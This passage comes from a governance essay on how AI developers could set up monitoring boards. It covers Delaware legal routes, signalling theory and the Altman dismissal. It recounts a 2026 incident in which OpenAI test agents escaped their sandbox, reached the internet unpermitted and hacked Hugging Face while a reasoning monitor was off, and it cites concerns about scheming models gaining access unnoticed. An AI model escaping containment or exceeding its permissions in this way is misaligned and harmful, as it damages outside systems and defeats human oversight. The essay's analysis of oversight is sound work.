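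China has gone further by requiring listed companies to give up their supervisory boards. Its revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, lets a company do without one if an audit committee of directors takes over the supervisory board's powers. At companies limited by shares, the committee needs at least three members, and more than half of them must hold no other post in the company. Employee representatives on the board of directors may join the committee. The securities regulator then required listed companies to make the change by 1 January 2026.

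When a rule applies to every listed company, self-selection is no longer a problem, but no similar companies remain under the old system for comparison. The first full year under the new rules has not ended yet, and frauds usually take years to surface (more than twenty in Olympus's case).

### Was the missing vote the problem?

Overseers with a vote did no better at Olympus than the auditors, which suggests that the lack of a vote doesn't explain the auditors' failure. Three of the company's fifteen directors were outsiders, at a time when only half of Japan's listed companies had any outside directors. They could vote on everything, but according to Aronson no information about the losses ever reached the board. GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance* reports that in December 2011 a committee Olympus had appointed to investigate the fraud called the outside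 directors "inappropriate and ineffective" and criticized the auditors just as harshly. Even if the auditors had been able to vote, the twelve inside directors would still have outnumbered them and the outside directors together. The board dismissed Woodford, who was president and had a vote, without investigating what he had said.

China's independent directors can vote too, and they have also disappointed. Li, Parsa and colleagues (2012), in *Is there an expectations gap in the roles of independent directors?*, argue that the directors fall short of expectations because their roles are unclear and they lack time, competence and objectivity. Song, in *Adapting Corporate Governance*, points to concentrated state control, politics and culture. Turning supervisors into directors will not by itself change any of these causes.

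Supporters of voting rights can reply that a vote helps indirectly, because managers respond to someone who may one day vote on their jobs but may not take seriously an auditor who can only give opinions. This is a good argument, and Olympus does not refute it, because its three outside directors, on a board of fifteen, had too few votes to threaten managers. A group with enough votes to dismiss the chief executive might well have got answers. But that group would have appointment power, so it would no longer be a monitoring board, and Wirecard's supervisors had that power and still did not get answers in time.

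The appointment of insiders explains more of what happened at Olympus. Ota had run the accounting division during part of the period he later had to examine. He already knew about the concealment, so he did not need better access or a vote. The three presidents who oversaw it had all come from the small finance office where it began, and Aronson notes that a Japanese chief executive could in practice choose both his successor and the directors. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it filled its monitoring board with people who had recently run its safety testing, because they would know where to look but would be examining some of their own work.

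This explanation does not cover two of the five auditors whom the panel blamed. They were outsiders who missed the fraud, and nobody accused them of hiding anything. Low status probably contributed, since people at Olympus who told the president the truth "risked being put out to pasture", according to an investigation report quoted by Insurance Journal. An auditor who hears only from frightened employees may learn nothing, even with every legal right to information. Aronson adds that managers discouraged employees from passing on information about questionable practices.

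The effect of thin staffing is harder to assess. *Caratteristiche e attività del Collegio Sindacale nelle aziende sanitarie pubbliche italiane*, a survey of statutory auditors at Italy's public healthcare organisations, found weaknesses in the resources available to them, but these organisations have different problems from listed companies. At Olympus, the accounting firms had plenty of staff and also failed to uncover the scheme, so more staff alone would probably not have been enough for the statutory auditors to find it. Staff would matter more to an honest monitor who already suspected wrongdoing and needed someone to go through the contracts.

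All of this evidence overrepresents failures. Olympus and Parmalat are famous because their monitors failed, whereas an auditor who talks a director out of an illegal deal leaves no scandal to study. The cases therefore cannot show how often monitors without a vote succeed, but they are better evidence of what goes wrong. At Olympus, a vote would have changed very little unless different people had held it.

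Japan's rule on nominations shows how hard it can be to replace auditors who are close to managers with independent ones. The auditors in office must consent to new candidates, so managers cannot simply impose a friend on an independent board of auditors. But if the auditors are already the managers' friends, they can use the same rule to block an outsider.

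## How a US AI company can set up a second board

Company law in Japan and Italy creates and protects the office of statutory auditor. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial arm and most other large US companies, provides no such office. A Delaware company that wants a monitoring board has to build one from legal devices designed for other purposes. The main difficulty is making the board last, since people who can set it up by agreement can usually abolish it the same way.

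### The single-board rule

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires that a corporation's business be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" let directors leave daily work to executives. Exceptions can be made elsewhere in the statute or in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, usually called the charter). If the charter gives some of the board's powers to other people, they exercise those powers and perform the accompanying duties to the extent the charter provides.

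Suppose a charter bars the company from releasing its most capable models without the consent of a separate five-member safety board. The board's members would hold part of the directors' power, and presumably some of the legal duties that come with it. Shareholders might sue them for carelessly refusing consent. An academic willing to read safety reports for a modest fee may not want that risk without insurance.

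A board that only inspects and reports should not need an exception to the single-board rule, because it manages nothing. The rule is much more of an obstacle to approval rights and operational control than to monitoring. An AI developer's directors can let a group of outsiders read every safety report and interview every engineer, but they cannot easily stop the next set of directors from reversing that decision.

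A monitor's reports may also change the directors' legal position. Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, employees' reports, and outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. This gives directors little legal reason to investigate for themselves. A director who had received a warning from a monitoring board would find it harder to claim she had relied in good faith on the managers' assurances. But a favourable report could protect directors who would otherwise have asked more questions.

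### Four routes

The table compares four ways to set up a second body under Delaware law. The answers are typical, but a particular charter or contract may change them.

| Route | Who can enforce its rights | Who can amend or abolish it | Do its members owe duties to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of directors | The committee itself, with powers the board has given it | The full board, unless the charter or bylaws protect the committee | Yes, as directors |
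| Parent body with a contractual approval right | The shareholder that signed the contract | The company and that shareholder, by agreement | Not under the contract alone, but a controlling shareholder can owe duties |
| Trust with a special class of shares | The trustees, as shareholders | The board and shareholders, usually with the trust's consent, and anyone whom the trust agreement allows to amend it | Trustees mainly owe duties under the trust, while the directors they elect owe them to the company |
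| Outside panel or board observer | Whoever signed the contract | The parties together, or one of them if the contract allows it | Usually only what the contract requires |

**A committee of directors** can receive nearly all of the board's authority over the business, so a safety committee could halt a release or commission an investigation. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. Every member must be a director, which rules out a committee of outsiders and means that members may have to examine decisions they voted for. The committee needs no court to make managers obey it as long as the full board supports it, but if the board sides with the managers, the committee's members are only a minority of the directors.

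Delaware law also allows something closer to Japan's statutory auditor. A charter may give particular directors more or less than one vote each, so a company could elect a safety director with a small fraction of a vote. She would attend meetings and owe a director's duties but have almost no say in the business. She would be easier to remove than a Japanese auditor, though, because holders of a simple majority of the shares can ordinarily dismiss a Delaware director without giving a reason.

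**A parent body with an approval right** relies on a different provision, Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which lets a company make contracts with its current or prospective shareholders despite the single-board rule. In such a contract, the company can promise not to take certain actions, or not to take them until named "persons or bodies" consent. A nonprofit that owns shares in a commercial AI developer could use such a contract to block releases without changing the developer's charter. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is the best-known holder of a contractual approval right.

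The other party to the contract must be a current or prospective shareholder, but the body that gives consent need not be. An investor could therefore put money into an AI company on condition that the company obtain an independent safety panel's approval before each major release. The panel would have a veto but would not be a party to the contract, so the investor and the company could agree to drop the clause, for example if the investor later wanted to sell its shares to a buyer who disliked the panel. To prevent this, the contract would need to let the panel enforce the clause itself and require the panel's consent to any change.

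A promise made under Section 122(18) is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would have forbidden it in the charter. The law that governs the contract determines the remedies for a broken promise. The holder of an approval right can normally use it in its own interest, but a shareholder that controls the company may owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully on behalf of others. A nonprofit parent that blocked a profitable release might then have to defend the decision against the other shareholders.

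A company can issue **a special class of shares to a trust**, whose trustees vote the shares. The Delaware Code requires the company's charter to set out the powers and rights of each class, and the charter can give this class the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses this structure.

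A special class of shares held by a trust is probably the hardest of the four arrangements to abolish from inside the company. Amending the charter requires approval from the board and the shareholders, and the special class ordinarily votes separately on any amendment that would damage its rights. The trust agreement is a possible weak point, because it may let somebody other than the trustees change the trust's terms. Assessing how secure the trustees are therefore requires reading both the charter and the trust agreement.

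The right to elect directors does not by itself entitle trustees to see any test results. They can ask the directors they elected, but those directors may have to keep what they know confidential. Trustees who learn little about the company may choose excellent directors and still not know whether managers are misleading them.

**An outside panel or board observer** is the simplest of the four to set up because it needs only a contract. The company could promise the panel access to documents, private interviews with staff and the right to publish. Under the Delaware Code, the single-board rule still applies to a contract that empowers an agent to act for the company, but a monitor doesn't need that power.

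If the company breaks its promise and refuses to hand over the log of a safety test, a court would probably award the panel's members little or nothing in damages, because they have lost no money. They need to get a court order before the release that makes the company produce the log. The contract should therefore provide for such an order, or for a fast arbitrator, and should require the company to pay the panel's lawyers. Even then, the company may be able to wait for the contract to expire. A board observer is in an even weaker position, because observer agreements commonly let directors send the observer out of the room while they take legal advice, which they are quite likely to do when discussing a manager's misconduct.

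None of the four is a good monitoring board as it stands, but a company could combine parts of them. It could issue one special share to a trust that runs the monitoring board. The share would carry no dividend and no vote for directors. The trust could only inspect the company, publish findings and vote on any change to those rights. Managers could no longer abolish the monitor on their own, and the monitor would have no say over the business. Delaware's courts might have to decide how far such rights could go. This still looks better than an ordinary contract with a panel, because the charter would protect the monitor's rights.

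### A board for internal deployment

Most discussion of oversight concerns the release of models to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, covers internal deployment, in which a developer makes a model available only within its own organisation. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced models to run first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released.

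They worry that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to carry out AI research, and that the model could gain access and resources without anyone noticing. They also worry that a company might use its models to gather economic and political power out of public view. A monitor that examined only public releases would miss both dangers.

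Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use and test models for scheming before staff begin to use them. They also want rules on who may use a model and for what. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce these policies through technical monitoring and human review.

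This proposal goes beyond monitoring because the board would also enforce the policy. If researchers gave a model too much access, a monitoring board would report it, but an enforcing board must be able to take the access away. If the board made the final decision on each internal use, it would have operational control over part of the company's research. A developer that relies on its own models for engineering could not easily separate decisions about what a model may do from decisions about how the research will proceed.

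A good argument for giving the board this power is that harm from an internal model could begin as soon as staff switch it on, so a report at the end of the quarter would come too late. But if the board approved a use of the model that went badly, somebody else would have to investigate both the managers and the board.

The recommendations are for AI companies, so each company would decide the board's legal form. Under Delaware law, a committee of directors could have the necessary authority. Executives could delegate that authority to a board of employees, but they could presumably take it back. An outside monitoring board could help either one by checking whether managers asked for approval when the policy required it and told the overseers everything they knew.

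### A safety committee required by law

The full board can ordinarily abolish a committee it created. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose changing corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. They examine the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and regard them as full of conflicts of interest. Under such a law, a startup would no longer have to invent its own structure, and its directors could not drop the committee when it became inconvenient.

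The committee's members would still be directors, elected by shareholders. Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms backing a startup usually demand seats on its board, and that a group of these investors often holds most of the votes. In one Delaware case they cite, a single firm acquired more than 65 per cent of a company's stock. A safety committee drawn from such a board might consist of people who need the company to grow quickly. The law could require independent members, but the investors would probably still choose them. A company could also avoid one state's rule by incorporating in another, unless Congress or enough states adopted the same requirement.

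Their account of OpenAI also shows that a legal power may achieve little on its own. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 had the legal power to do so. Within days, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which, according to their letter, had promised them all jobs. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November under a reconstituted board. A mandatory committee would have had no more legal power than those directors, and would not have persuaded employees to accept its decision just by existing. It might have helped indirectly, by collecting evidence that the directors could show to staff and investors when they acted.

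### What the EU code asks of boards

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, includes a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to define who at each level of the organisation is responsible for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. They can assign oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, such as a council. Others in the company manage the risks, and internal or external auditors may assure the overseers that the company's methods are adequate. The company must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

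A US company could therefore have a monitoring board of outsiders do the overseeing without giving its members seats on the board of directors. The commitment on information is particularly useful to such a board, since Wirecard's supervisors and Olympus's auditors lacked access to information in practice.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires all developers that offer such models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that disbanded its oversight body would not automatically break the Act, but it would have to convince the Commission that it was meeting its duties in some other way.

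### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems
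- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company deals with what they find

This is a sensible way to get information to directors, because the committee would hear from the auditor and the internal team as well as from managers, and would have the power to act on what it heard. But all these checks examine the technology. An auditor could confirm that every control on a model works and still not check whether the chief executive told the directors the truth about the model.

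The accord also leaves out details that determine how good the checks will be. It sets no standards for what the auditor must test and does not identify the auditors, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage, because a licensing system could be slow and rigid. The arrangement is less attractive from a monitor's point of view, because an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason not to upset the people who renew it.

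The timetable makes this worse. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting with the government on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. At a company without an existing committee, managers could choose the auditor before the directors meant to oversee the audit had met. The committee could correct this by deciding for itself whether to keep the auditor.

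The committee's independence also depends on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the directors on its committee hold their seats with his support. The signatories have not promised minority shareholders anything like the seat they have in Italy.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It may still be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute notes an argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their promises because they made them in public. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices and is likely to compel testimony and documents, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's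 AI Strategy* (2026).

This theory would work best against a false statement of fact, such as a company's claim to have hired an independent auditor when it had not. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce. The accord also includes the possibility that lawmakers will turn its commitments into law, and they would then have to define "robust" and "independent". Until they do, the FTC would have to learn that a company had broken its promise before it could act, and the people best placed to tell it would be the internal team, the auditor and the committee, all of whom the company selects.

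## What the board must see to verify managers' conduct

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, they had as much power over a chief executive as any board can have. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the whole organisation, most of them were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. But by their own account they lacked reliable information, because Altman's lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (OpenAI, 2023).

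Former directors testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Former directors also described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

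If directors can dismiss the chief executive but learn about the company's most important product from social media, they need access to the launch plan rather than more power. At OpenAI, a monitor with no power over Sam Altman could also have read the launch plan if it had the right to see it.

Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts. A special committee of the new board then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal,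 and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. But the board could have sincerely believed that Altman had misled it and been wrong, so readers of the summary still cannot tell whether he did.

OpenAI's old board dismissed Sam Altman before WilmerHale investigated. When almost all the staff threatened to leave, the directors had published one sentence about his candour and no evidence for it. WilmerHale had no power to dismiss anyone, but it saw a great deal of evidence because the special committee gave it the authority to examine it. A monitoring board needs the same authority before a crisis begins, and it must know what to ask for.

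### Why managers tell a monitor less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) gives one reason why a chief executive may tell a powerful board very little. In the model, the chief executive knows something about the company that the board doesn't. The board both advises and monitors him. He first decides whether to share what he knows, and the board then decides how hard to monitor. If its monitoring succeeds, it can impose its own choice of project. Otherwise he chooses the project, with whatever advice the board can offer.

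A manager who shares information with the board gets better advice. But a well-informed board has more to gain from interfering, so it monitors him more closely, and he wants to stay in control. A very independent board would interfere often, so he withholds information, and the board then advises and monitors badly. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier, less independent board that learns more from the manager.

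One response is to have separate bodies advise and monitor the manager, as two-tier boards partly do. The manager can then speak freely to his advisers, as long as they don't pass on what he tells them. But the monitor no longer hears what he would have told it in exchange for advice, so the split hurts if the monitor depended on what he volunteered. The split helps if the company mainly needs good advice, or if the monitor can get information on its own.

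A monitoring board without operational control is an awkward case for this theory. It cannot overrule the manager, which supports the intuition that people tell a powerless body more, but it also has no advice to offer him. He therefore gains nothing by talking to it, and his safest course is to answer its questions and volunteer nothing.

The board could encourage managers to talk by giving them advice, but it would then risk its independence, as Italian statutory auditors do when they advise on tax. A better solution is to give the board information that doesn't depend on managers' willingness to share it.

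### How much an unchecked report can tell a board

A manager who does report may still distort the facts. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from someone with slightly different interests when the listener cannot check what that person says.

Suppose a manager knows how risky an internal test is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. He sends the board a message, and the board decides how closely to scrutinise the test. The board wants its scrutiny to match the risk, r. The manager wants slightly less, r − b, where b is called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual scrutiny and the level it wants. Sending a message adds nothing to the manager's loss, whether the message is true or false.

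Exact reports cannot work. A manager with a bias of 0.05 wants the board to treat each risk as 0.05 lower than it is. If he knew the board would believe him, he would report a risk of 0.60 as 0.55 to get the scrutiny he wanted. The board would expect this and add 0.05 to every report. He would then have to report 0.50 to get the same scrutiny, and so on, until the board could learn nothing from the reports.

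Rough categories can survive, because understating the risk by a whole category would bring the manager much less scrutiny than even he wants. When the board hears "low", it knows only that the risk lies somewhere in the low range, so it chooses the midpoint of that range. For the categories to hold, a manager whose test falls exactly on the border between two of them must be indifferent between the two messages. His preferred scrutiny must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper one has length U, this works out as:

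L = U + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one above it. With N ranges, the shortest of which has length s, the lengths have to add up to the whole scale:

Ns + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since s must be greater than zero, N different messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. (Crawford and Sobel's own example has the bias pointing upwards, which only reverses the order of the ranges.)

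With a bias of 0.05, three messages give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The board can learn at most this much:

| Manager's message | Actual risk | Scrutiny the board chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

With a bias of 0.01, the manager's reports can distinguish up to seven levels. A bias of 0.25 is just large enough to rule out even two. The board then learns nothing from the reports and does best to apply scrutiny of 0.5 to everything.

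The most reassuring message, "low", is also the vaguest, because it covers more than half the scale. "High" is quite precise, because a manager who wants less scrutiny has no reason to exaggerate. A board should therefore take bad news from managers seriously but not be much reassured by good news.

Nobody can measure a real manager's bias precisely, and the model leaves out things that keep people honest. It assumes a single conversation with no penalty for lying, but real managers report repeatedly and may lose their jobs if the board catches them in a lie. This threat works only if someone can later find out the truth.

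### Records that a manager cannot invent

The limit in Crawford and Sobel's example arises because any manager can send any message. A checkable record prevents this. If a computer writes the result of a safety test to a log that managers cannot edit, a manager whose model failed cannot show a genuine log of a pass. His bias toward less scrutiny no longer matters, because he cannot change the result.

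Such records can be useful even when the manager chooses which of them to show. Suppose a log records a test score from 1 to 10, and the board knows the log exists. A manager with a 10 will show it. The board then knows that anyone who shows nothing scored 9 or less, so a manager with a 9 does better to show the log too. The same reasoning continues down the scale, in a process economists call unravelling, until only a manager with the worst score has no reason to show the log.

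Unravelling works only if the board knows that the record exists, can tell a genuine record from a forgery, and assumes the worst when the record is missing. All three conditions failed during KPMG's investigation of Wirecard. An AI developer's monitoring board should therefore have an index of the company's records and be able to read the originals without asking a manager to fetch them.

A genuine record may also be out of date. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach points out that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes, for example after an update or when staff start relying on it for something new. She recommends that directors ask what the system does now and who relies on it, as well as whether someone approved it.

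### The weeks before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI has since published a good deal about the preceding weeks, so we can ask what a monitoring board would have needed to see, and when.

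The first signs came in late May when, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw AI agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) communicating with one another and reaching the internet, although the company had allowed neither. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the models had reached the internet by 26 May.

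On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to the agents. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and AI policy advocates who criticise OpenAI's restructuring, dates the resumption to 7 July. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May.

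OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run on these evaluations. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack on 20 July. Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the timeline from a conference talk by OpenAI, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

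An even earlier warning apparently came months before the incident, when two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This account comes from a *New York Times* article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The *Times* reporters saw messages, but the employees are anonymous. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

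The table shows what a monitoring board could have used at each step. The access rights are proposals, and OpenAI has not published most of the records.

| Step | Record | Who knew | Right that would have brought it to a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier: employees warn that tests lack monitoring | The emails and the replies | Two employees and the executives who answered them | A direct channel for staff, and access to executives' correspondence about safety |
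| Late May: agents break the rules of their tests | Test logs, and any notes the team made | An internal team | Private interviews with testing staff, and direct access to the logs |
| 27 June: the evaluation continues after an alert | The alert and the decision not to stop | On-call staff | An automatic copy of every decision to continue after a serious alert |
| 4 to 7 July: outage, repair and restart | The incident file and any approval of the restart | The leaders of the response, who lacked the full story from May | Notice before a restart, with the file attached |
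| Throughout: monitoring software does not run | The settings that determine which tests it covers | Presumably whoever set up the tests | A current list of unmonitored tests, with the name of whoever approved each one |

Both theories above assume that the manager knows the truth and that the only problem is getting him to tell it. But in July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know everything that other people at OpenAI had seen, so even a perfectly honest account from them to a board would have been incomplete. The missing knowledge is an example of Fama and Jensen's specific information, and a monitor gets it by speaking to people at several levels of the company.

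The right to see a list of unmonitored tests looks like the most useful of these rights for the effort it takes. The list is short, and a board member needs no technical training to ask why a test of a model's hacking skills is on it. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters account that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. A board that saw such a default could have asked about it months before the attack, without having to predict anything about the attack.

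Access to everything would probably be much less useful to the board than access to the exceptions, which are tests run without monitoring, alerts that somebody overrode, and restarts after a failure. According to the same account, the evaluations produced so much data that OpenAI's own employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Five part-time board members with access to the logs would probably have found little.

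A monitor who read only the June alert would probably have accepted the staff's judgement. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but nobody outside the company knows how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. A monitor who also knew about the May observation and the employees' emails would have had a good reason to ask the executives what had changed since the warning.

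Timing is a more serious objection. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in, and most boards would not have met in that time. Automatic notices help, because a board's staff can read them between meetings. But a monitoring board could not have ordered the evaluation to stop, so it would have had to persuade someone with the power to stop it.

Much of this timeline concerns judgement, and the on-call staff were probably not managers. A decision to let a test continue may be wrong without being misconduct. The emails are more relevant to a monitoring board because they suggest that executives received a specific warning and put the release schedule first. The board would then want to know what those executives told the directors about monitoring. Nobody has made that public, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know whether OpenAI's safety committee heard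 about the earlier failures.

An investigator also needs the right to decide how far back to look. When OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was sensible for studying how the agents behaved, but it excluded the decisions people made in May and June, which would matter most to anyone examining managers' conduct.

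Legal reporting duties might not have filled the gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a model goes on the market. The main model in this case never went on the market.

To check managers' conduct, a board needs to see who received an alert and what they decided, but it rarely needs the technical details in test logs. Companies will object that each extra person with access to the logs could leak them or lose a laptop, which is a reasonable worry because the logs may describe working methods of attack. The board can instead read the logs on the company's premises with the technical content blacked out. If members suspect that someone has blacked out too much, they can ask an independent specialist with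 clearance to compare the two versions.

### Hearing from staff directly

Most of the rights in the table depend on written records. Staff who dare to speak up can also tell a board about things that nobody recorded.

At least one OpenAI employee has taken a security concern directly to the board. A hacker broke into the company's internal messaging systems in early 2023, and management told employees and the board that April. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He says the company accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political (The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024)). Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman said the dismissal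 had nothing to do with the memo.

Neither outsiders nor his former colleagues can tell which account is right. An employee considering writing to a board will notice that the last person who did so lost his job, whatever the reason. So a monitoring board has to protect its sources visibly. It could, for example, require the company to notify it before dismissing anyone who has contacted it in the past two years, and examine the reasons itself. To avoid revealing its sources, it would need notice of every dismissal on the safety and security teams.

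After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The company has not made clear whether the two employees who worried about monitoring used it. They did write to top executives, who could change the testing schedule but wanted to keep it. If hotline reports go first to managers, or to lawyers who work for them, a monitoring board may learn as little from the hotline as KPMG learned from Wirecard's whistleblowing system. The board should receive each report at the same time as the company.

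Contracts can also keep people quiet. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a group of current and former employees claimed in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive nondisparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, to stop workers from raising concerns. A monitoring board should ask for the company's standard employment and severance agreements, which are easy to read. If a clause stops former staff from talking to the board, the board can learn something about the managers who approved it.

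California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

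The last rule is a good one for any monitoring board to copy. But the Act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover contractors, or a finance manager who sees a false statement in a paper for the directors. The danger must also be very large, roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Reporting a lie to the directors about something smaller is protected only if the lie breaks the Act in some other way, such as by breaching the safety framework that a large developer must publish. Not For Private Gain notes that, in OpenAI's case, such a breach can lead to penalties.

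The Act also protects employees only if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over them, or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. An outside monitoring board is none of these. A company could solve this by naming the board as the operator of its internal channel, so that a report to the board counted as a report to the company. It could also promise in its employment contracts not to retaliate against anyone who speaks to the board, and extend the promise to contractors and to staff in every department.

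Protection from retaliation doesn't oblige anybody to act on a warning. The two employees at OpenAI got an answer from executives, and nobody has reported that they suffered for writing, but they didn't get the monitoring they asked for. A channel to the board would have put their warning in front of people who weren't responsible for releasing a product.

### What no record shows

A record can show what managers knew and did, but rarely why. The file on the June alert may contain the decision to let the evaluation continue and a line of explanation. It won't show whether the staff misread the evidence or assumed their bosses would be angry about a delay. The executives' emails are unusual because they include the reason.

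Managers can also settle things in conversation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). If that happened in person or by phone, no file would contain the contradiction. A monitor could find it only by interviewing both people separately and comparing their answers, which is one reason to insist on private interviews. Honest people may remember the same meeting differently, so the monitor should interview them soon afterwards.

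If the monitoring board can read more of the company's written records, managers may avoid putting decisions in writing, for example by phoning instead of emailing. The company can make this harder by requiring certain decisions to be in writing before they take effect. Suppose a test that was stopped after a security incident can be restarted only with a signed note giving the reason. An engineer who restarts it on a spoken instruction then breaks the rule, and so does the manager who gave the instruction. The board can detect this by comparing the time of the restart with the time of the note.

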